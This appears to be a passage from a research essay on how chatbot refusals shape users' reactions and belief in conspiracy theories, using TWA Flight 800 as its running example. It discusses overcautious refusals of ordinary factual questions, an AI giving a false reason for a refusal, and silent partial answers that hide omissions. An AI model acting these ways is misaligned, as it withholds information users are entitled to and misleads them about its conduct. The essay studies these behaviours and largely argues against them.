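The reaction presumably also depends on what the person needed. Suh, Heidari and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16 about refusals in conversations on mental health, where refusals have reportedly caused harm. Someone in distress has far more at stake than a participant rating a reply about household chemicals. Someone wondering about a plane crash is somewhere in between, though a passenger's relative would have more at stake.

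### Belief is missing from the results

Researchers have studied chatbot refusals and belief separately. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned some participants to a chatbot that refused to answer a question about a conspiracy theory, then measured how strongly they believed the theory.

| Study | Did people get refusals at random? | Did they ask about a disputed claim? | Did researchers measure belief in it? |
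|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Pasch | No | Not analyzed separately | No |
| Nahar and colleagues | Yes | No; polarizing topics left out | No |
| Costello and colleagues, on the Trump and Kirk shootings | No planned refusals | Yes | Yes |

Satisfaction is not a measure of belief, because people can like an answer better than a refusal without fully believing it. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

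The debunking experiments measured belief, which is the relevant outcome, but their comparison groups are unsuitable for studying refusals. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues on the Trump and Kirk shootings, the people who talked about pets received no correction, but they had not asked for one and no chatbot had refused them. They can represent users who never raise the subject, but not those who are refused when they do.

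### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment would start with people who are unsure about a theory, because their belief can move in either direction. Costello and colleagues recruited such people to test whether an AI could argue for conspiracy theories. Participants should choose a theory they want to know about and type the question in their own words.

Everyone would read the same short introduction to the theory. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of six groups. Five groups would ask the chatbot about the theory, and each would get a different response: a direct refusal, an explained refusal, a redirection, partial compliance or engagement. The sixth would ask about something unrelated. Costello and colleagues left out such a group when they compared arguments for and against conspiracy theories, because earlier work had found almost no change in belief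 among people who chatted about another subject. Researchers would need one here to tell whether a refusal raised anyone's belief.

Participants would then answer separate questions about whether the theory is true, whether the government is covering something up, and why they think the chatbot replied as it did. The researchers would measure reactance with Dillard and Shen's questions. They could also offer links to an official report, a news article and a documentary promoting the theory, and record which ones participants opened. After several weeks, they would measure belief again and ask what participants had read in the meantime.

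The timing of any change in belief would help separate the possible explanations. If belief rises immediately, before anyone has opened a link, that would suggest reactance or an inference of suppression. If it rises only in the following weeks, and mainly among participants who searched for more information, bad sources are a more likely cause. If refused participants never believe more or less strongly than the group that asked about something else, but continue to believe more strongly than the group that got engagement, the refusal has only deprived them of a correction.

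Reactance and the inference of suppression would still be difficult to tell apart. Researchers could separate them by telling half of the people who get a direct refusal that the chatbot declines all questions about plane crashes. The refusal would then be little evidence about Flight 800, but it would still block the answer. If their belief still rose, reactance would be the better explanation.

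The experiment would have to be much larger than most of those on refusals. Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two groups. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a little under 4 points, or about the same share of the scale as the black boxes added in Nyhan and colleagues' first experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is:

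2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 700

Six groups would therefore need about 4,200 people. Nahar and colleagues had 120 people per group, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.36 standard deviations or more, which is 9 points on the same scale. If they had measured belief and found no difference, they could easily have missed an effect worth knowing about.

The figure of 700 people per group is for one planned comparison, such as a direct refusal against the unrelated question. Comparing all five kinds of reply with the unrelated question, with a strict correction for multiple comparisons, would raise it to about 1,040. Testing whether the effect differs by 0.15 standard deviations between two equal-sized groups of users, such as those who trust the government and those who don't, would take about 2,800 people for each kind of reply. Asking about belief beforehand can make the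 estimates more precise, and if first and second ratings correlate at 0.7, about 360 people per group would be enough instead of 700. The first rating should come some days earlier, among questions on other subjects, so that participants don't guess the purpose.

Finding no effect would also be useful, because with 700 people per group the margin of error would be about 0.1 standard deviations either way, which would rule out anything more than a small average effect.

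Dropout could bias the comparison, since the people most annoyed by a refusal may be the first to leave. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues lost 5.1% of the people assigned to a full dialogue but only 0.8% of those who got a single message. Their results held up under a conservative assumption about the missing people, which was easier because the effects were large. A 4-point effect could disappear under the same test. To allow for a quarter of participants not returning for the later survey, researchers would need to start with about 930 people per group.

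The follow-up also creates an ethical problem. Researchers normally explain an experiment and correct any false impressions at the end of the session, but if they told refused participants about the fuel tank then, the later survey would measure the effect of that explanation. Waiting might leave some people more convinced of a false theory for several weeks because of the experiment. Using an old theory with few practical consequences would limit the harm, so Flight 800 would be a better choice than vaccines.

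## Ways of declining that may provoke less resistance

Developers have to decide how their chatbots should word refusals, although no one has yet tested how the wording affects users' resistance. The closest evidence, from studies of unwelcome advice, requests for favors and removed social media posts, suggests that gentle wording makes people less angry but does little to stop them wondering what the chatbot is hiding. A specific, believable reason is more likely to reduce that suspicion.

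Rewording alone is unlikely to change beliefs much. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices, such as whether to tell a story or whether to present one side of an argument or both. On average, the choice had only a small effect on how persuasive a message was. Some choices don't seem to affect reactance either. *Message effects on psychological reactance* found no significant difference between stressing the benefits of following advice and stressing the costs of ignoring it.

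### Orders and prohibitions

Forceful language has the most evidence against it. In *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, 190 Americans who were not yet fully vaccinated against COVID-19 read a post that appeared to come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Some read "You MUST get" a vaccine, and others read "Please choose to get" one. The forceful version raised the average perceived threat to their freedom from 3.09 to 3.97 on a 7-point scale. In *You Must Stay at Home!*, Krpan and Dolan also found that commands about COVID-19 made people feel threatened and angry.

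"I can't answer that" contains no instructions, but some longer refusals do, such as telling the user not to spread rumors. Leaving these instructions out should reduce reactance. It wouldn't affect whether the user infers suppression, because they still wouldn't know why the chatbot refused.

*Proscriptive Injunctions Can Elicit Greater Reactance and Lower Legitimacy Perceptions* (Pavey, Churchill and Sparks, 2021) reports five experiments in which telling people what not to do provoked more reactance than telling them what to do, and people saw it as less legitimate. A chatbot might therefore provoke less resistance by saying "You can read the accident report" than "Don't trust what you read online", though nobody has tested this in a refusal.

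A chatbot can sound confident without giving orders. Kalny and Walter (2024), in *Tipping the Scales of Psychological Reactance*, point out that experiments often mix commands with confident statements of fact. When they separated the two, commands increased anger and the sense of threat. A chatbot can, for example, state firmly that a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 without telling anyone what to believe.

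Humor is a risky way to soften a message. Half the participants in the vaccine experiment read a joke about surviving the ball pit at an arcade as a child. The joke reduced reactance to the extent that people found it funny, but it also directly increased reactance by nearly twice as much. Joking would probably do worse in a reply about a fatal plane crash.

### Reminding people that they are free to choose

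A restoration postscript is a closing sentence that tells readers the decision is still theirs. People asking for favors use a version of it when they add "but you are free to accept or refuse". In 2013 the communication researcher Christopher Carpenter combined 42 studies of this technique, with about 22,000 participants. PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know* reported that the technique doubled the chance that someone would agree, and Vice's *Get What You Want from People* suggested that it might make most other techniques unnecessary.

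The technique now looks much weaker. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 52 experiments with 19,528 participants and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. But it judged only seven of the studies to have a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.40), a range that includes both no effect and a fairly useful one. It also estimated that only about 6% of studies like these should find a significant result, barely more than the 5% expected if the technique did nothing.

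In experiments on reactance, the postscript helped after forceful messages but not after mild ones. In *Reactance, Restoration, and Cognitive Structure*, which tested recycling messages on 143 people, a forceful message produced a boomerang effect compared with a control group, and a postscript helped to counter it. Bessarabova, Miller and Russell (2017), in *A Further Exploration of the Effects of Restoration Postscripts on Reactance*, found the same pattern in recycling intentions among 134 people.

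A postscript may even do harm after a mild message, according to *The Dynamics of Reactance and Cognitive Structure* (Bessarabova, 2010). This may be because the postscript brings up a threat the reader hadn't noticed. Bessarabova also measured people's attitudes immediately, after one minute and after two minutes, and concluded that the effects of reactance may not last. If that is true of refusals, a user might calm down before forming any lasting opinion about the crash.

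A restoration postscript such as "You're free to make up your own mind" is a poor fit for a refusal because it affirms the user's freedom to believe what they like, when the refusal has blocked their freedom to know what happened. Only an answer or a useful source can restore that freedom. Some versions could also increase suspicion, since a person who reads "I can't discuss this, but you're free to draw your own conclusions" may well take it as a hint.

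### Politeness

The most relevant experiment on politeness used a chatbot that gave advice. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people each role-played two short conversations. For example, someone might pretend to have high blood pressure and tell the chatbot that they planned to eat a large fast-food meal. GPT-4o then wrote a reply that tried to change their mind.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three chatbot styles. The direct chatbot stated what the person should and should not do. The polite one made suggestions, such as "have you considered trying a lighter meal". The third used "verbal leakage", hesitations and slips of the tongue that seem to reveal what the speaker really thinks. For example, it might start to call a purchase unnecessary, then correct itself.

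| Average rating (1–7) or share of responses | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| No effect on what the person intended to do | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Person intended to follow the advice | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Politeness clearly reduced the signs of reactance, although some participants found the polite chatbot bland or patronizing. But the direct chatbot was blunt and also gave orders, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to courtesy. A refusal such as "I can't answer that" is blunt but doesn't give an order, so making it more polite might have a smaller effect.

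After the direct chatbot told one participant to go to bed, they wanted to watch television to spite it, "even though I knew it was correct". Reactance changed what this participant wanted to do but not what they believed. Similarly, a user who resents a refusal could look for a documentary about the missile without yet finding the theory any more convincing.

Courtesy may have a small effect on suspicion. Several participants thought the direct chatbot had "an agenda", so a blunt tone can make people question a chatbot's motives. However, Cox and colleagues did not measure whether participants thought the chatbot was withholding information, and a polite refusal gives no more explanation than a rude one. Someone who suspects the Navy could still read "I'm so sorry, but I'm afraid I can't discuss that" as a sign that the chatbot is hiding something.

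Verbal leakage would be a terrible way to refuse, because a chatbot that wrote "The Navy, um, I mean, I can't discuss that" would seem to have let a secret slip.

Cox and colleagues cite a study in which people refused a friend's request using words such as "could" and "may". These refusals seemed polite but did not necessarily make the friend less persistent.

### Giving a reason

Social media platforms have much more experience explaining why they withhold something. Most of the research concerns Reddit, a site made up of separate communities whose volunteer moderators remove posts that break the rules, often without telling the person who wrote them.

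In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair, especially if they learned something new from the explanation. It didn't seem to matter whether they thought a person or a bot had provided it.

Users who received no notice often made up their own explanations. When a political post disappeared, some decided that the moderators were biased or silencing dissent, and one offered an antisemitic conspiracy theory. *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (West, 2018) also collected users' own theories of moderation in a survey of 519 people. Tech Policy Press' *Pro-Abortion, Anti-Abortion Activists Have One Thing in Common* describes research in which activists on both sides of the abortion debate believed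 that platforms' unexplained decisions had ideological motives.

These studies support the idea that people are more likely to infer suppression when they get no explanation, but none of them assigned explanations at random. Moderators may be more likely to explain a removal when the user has plainly broken a rule, and such removals would seem fairer even without an explanation. The users were also judging moderators' motives, not whether a disputed claim was true.

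A vague reason for declining may be little better than no reason. Some users in Jhaver and colleagues' survey complained about subjective rules, such as a requirement that posts fit a community's "aesthetic". A few suspected moderators of keeping the rules unclear so that they could defend any removal. A chatbot that declines to discuss Flight 800 because it is "a sensitive topic" invites the same suspicion, since almost any topic could be called sensitive.

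Explanations also seem to affect behavior. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied a sample of 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* and found that users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined the wording of explanations in *Who, Why, and How*, using 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025. They counted users as resistant if moderators kept removing an unusually large share of their posts.

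Longer, more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, while messages that explained causes or had a warm tone were associated with less. This suggests that a good explanation is short and specific. The link between length and resistance was more than four times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for problems with a user's account. Reasoned explanations seemed to help with formatting mistakes, which users can easily correct. A person who asks about a plane crash has no mistake to correct, so even a well-reasoned refusal may annoy them.

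Users were also more likely to keep posting within the rules when a bot removed their content than when a human moderator did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take an automated decision less personally. People may also take a chatbot's refusal less personally, if it doesn't comment on their character.

The study was observational, and moderators may write longer messages to people who are already causing trouble. Most users had no further posts removed, so some of the differences in resistance are statistically significant only because the sample is very large. Continuing to break rules also differs from believing a conspiracy theory.

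Bayes' rule gives a clearer idea of what a reason could do for belief. Take the earlier user who expected a refusal 60% of the time if the missile theory was true and 30% if it was false, and whose belief therefore rose from 10% to 18%. Suppose the chatbot adds that it doesn't discuss any air accidents, and the user thinks there is a 50% chance that this is so. In that case it always refuses; otherwise it refuses at the old rates. The probability of a refusal is then:

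- if a missile hit the plane: (50% × 100%) + (50% × 60%) = 80%
- if no missile hit the plane: (50% × 100%) + (50% × 30%) = 65%

The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.2, and belief rises only to 12%. A reason the user only half believes therefore removes about three-quarters of the increase. A false reason could strengthen the belief once someone tests it, and anyone could have tested Claude's false claim that it did not criticize political leaders.

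### Offering an alternative

Offering an alternative should reduce reactance if it meets the same need as the request. A link to the accident report might meet the need of a user who wants to know what happened to the plane, but an offer to discuss the history of aviation would not. Pavey and colleagues' results also support ending a refusal with something the user can do.

Telling users where else to look could also make them less likely to suspect suppression, because a chatbot that was hiding the evidence would be unlikely to say where to find it. This works less well if the user distrusts the source, and for Flight 800 the obvious source is a government report. Links to both the report and independent coverage would be harder to dismiss.

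A good source helps mainly because it can supply the missing correction and keep the user away from worse sources. But users have to open it, and reading a list of facts had little effect on people with theories about the Trump and Kirk shootings. If a refusal states the main finding before giving the source, users see that finding even if they don't click the link.

### The case for and against partial compliance

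Partial compliance avoids most of these problems because it does not look like a refusal. Zheng and colleagues' participants liked it best of the four kinds, and there is a reasonable case for it. Every answer leaves something out, and a chatbot that listed all its omissions would be unreadable. Announcing an omission can also arouse suspicion, as the black boxes did in Nyhan and colleagues' experiments. A chatbot that leaves out the missile without comment gives the user less to be suspicious of.

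If a chatbot leaves something out without saying so, the user has no reason to look for it elsewhere. Developers' rules on openness reflect this objection. It doesn't apply to irrelevant details the user didn't ask for, but it does apply when someone asks about a missile and gets a paragraph on the complexity of air accidents instead.

Hidden omissions could also damage trust more when people find them. No experiment seems to have tested this with chatbots, but Jhaver and colleagues' survey offers a parallel. About 42% of participants learned of the removal only when the researchers contacted them, and many complained that nobody had told them. One accepted the removal but wrote that "it's not ok that I didn't get informed". People who had noticed the removal themselves were more likely to consider it fair, though that is only a correlation.

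Whether concealment pays depends on how many users find out. Suppose that hiding an omission preserves a certain amount of trust if the user never notices, and costs four times as much if they do. Then it pays only if fewer than one in five users notice:

80% × 1 = 20% × 4

The figure of four is invented. The real number could be lower, or it could be much higher because one user can post a screenshot for thousands of others to see. People who ask about conspiracy theories may also be unusually likely to check.

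People may like partial compliance because it gives them some information, rather than because it hides the refusal. Zheng and colleagues' participants did notice that these replies fell short of what they had asked for. If people value the information, a chatbot could give the same partial answer, add a sentence about what it has left out, and lose little goodwill. Researchers could test this by showing people the same reply with and without that sentence. For a question such as the one about Flight 800, disclosing the omission seems better even if it loses some goodwill, because the user wanted the part that was left out.

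### Five replies to the question about Flight 800

The following replies all respond to the question "Was TWA Flight 800 shot down by a Navy missile?" The third and fourth assume that an airline operates the chatbot and really has the rule the reply describes.

| Reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." |
| Courteous refusal | "That's an understandable question, and you're free to make up your own mind, but I'm afraid I can't discuss it." |
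| Explained refusal with a source | "I can't discuss any air accidents, because the airline has set me up to help only with bookings. The National Transportation Safety Board's report on Flight 800 is public." |
| Open partial answer | "Investigators concluded that the center wing fuel tank exploded, most likely after a short circuit. I've left out the arguments for and against a missile, because the airline limits me to official findings on every crash. You can check the evidence in the National Transportation Safety Board's report, *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean*." |
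| Engagement | "The evidence is strongly against it. Investigators concluded that a fuel tank exploded, though they weren't certain what ignited it. Many witnesses saw a streak of light, but most of them had probably seen burning fuel from the damaged plane. Is there something in particular that makes you suspect a missile?" |

By definition, the direct refusal leaves the user without a correction. There is good evidence that people find such replies frustrating and opaque. Some may also become more inclined to believe in the missile, but this is an extrapolation from older research on censorship and redaction.

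The courteous refusal would probably cause less anger, but the evidence comes from Cox and colleagues' experiment on advice and may not apply to refusals. The reply would probably leave suspicion largely intact, because it doesn't explain why the chatbot refused. This is also an extrapolation, but a fairly safe one. The user still misses the correction.

The refusal that gives an explanation and a source should do more to keep the user from inferring suppression. If the user believes the policy covers every accident, then by Bayes' rule the refusal is no evidence about this one. The surveys of Reddit users are consistent with this, but they measured perceived fairness rather than belief. The reply contains no facts about the crash, so correcting the user's belief depends on whether they read the report.

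The open partial answer gives the user the main finding and says where the gap is. The debunking experiments are good evidence that facts can lower belief in a conspiracy theory, but this reply doesn't address the witnesses' accounts, which may be the user's main reason for suspecting a missile. The redaction experiments suggest that a visible gap would cancel part of the benefit. Describing what is missing might leave the user less to imagine than blacking it out does, but that is a guess, as is the judgment that this reply would do less harm than the first three.

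Engagement has the strongest evidence, because in the debunking experiments even a single message answering people's reasons lowered their belief. The reply above may do less at first because the user hasn't given any reasons, which is why it ends with a question. The chatbot has withheld nothing, so there is no refusal to resent or interpret, though a committed believer may still call the answer a cover story. If the chatbot is likely to get the facts wrong, the open partial answer may be safer, provided the chatbot has a reliable source for the few facts it gives.

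On a subject as well documented as TWA Flight 800, an operator that is free to choose has little reason to prefer an AI that openly gives a partial answer over one that discusses the arguments. It would be odd for the AI to withhold the arguments about a missile while recommending a report that discusses them.

### When a short refusal is enough

A firm, brief refusal is often right when the user wants dangerous instructions. If someone asks how to make an airliner's fuel tank explode, a chatbot that refuses is withholding a method, not the truth about a disputed event. The user may well infer that a method exists, but this doesn't support any theory about Flight 800. Refusing also doesn't deprive the user of a correction, because the request contains no mistaken belief.

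Explaining a refusal in detail can be harmful. Jhaver and colleagues warn that people acting in bad faith can use information about how moderation works to get around it, and a chatbot that identifies exactly what triggered a refusal tells the user what to reword. Zhou and colleagues found that the link between long messages and resistance was especially strong for harmful content. Cox and colleagues cite research in which people generally thought that robots should be direct and formal when declining inappropriate requests. *A case for directives* also notes that people understand direct, explicit messages more easily than indirect ones.

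A refusal can be brief and still include the reason, as in "I won't help with damaging aircraft." Someone with an innocent purpose, such as a student of accident investigation, then knows what to clarify. A longer reply is better if the person seems to be in distress or at risk.

Even a short reason for refusing can reveal too much. If a user asks whether a named person has a medical condition, a chatbot with access to that person's records should give the same refusal whether or not the condition appears in them. It could say "I can't share anyone's medical information" rather than "I can't share that diagnosis", which reveals that there is one.

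Many messages combine a factual question with a dangerous request. Someone might ask whether a Navy missile brought down Flight 800 and how to build such a missile. The chatbot can discuss the crash in full and refuse the rest in a sentence. If it refuses the whole message with "I can't help with that", the user can't tell which half was the problem, and may assume it was the question about the Navy.
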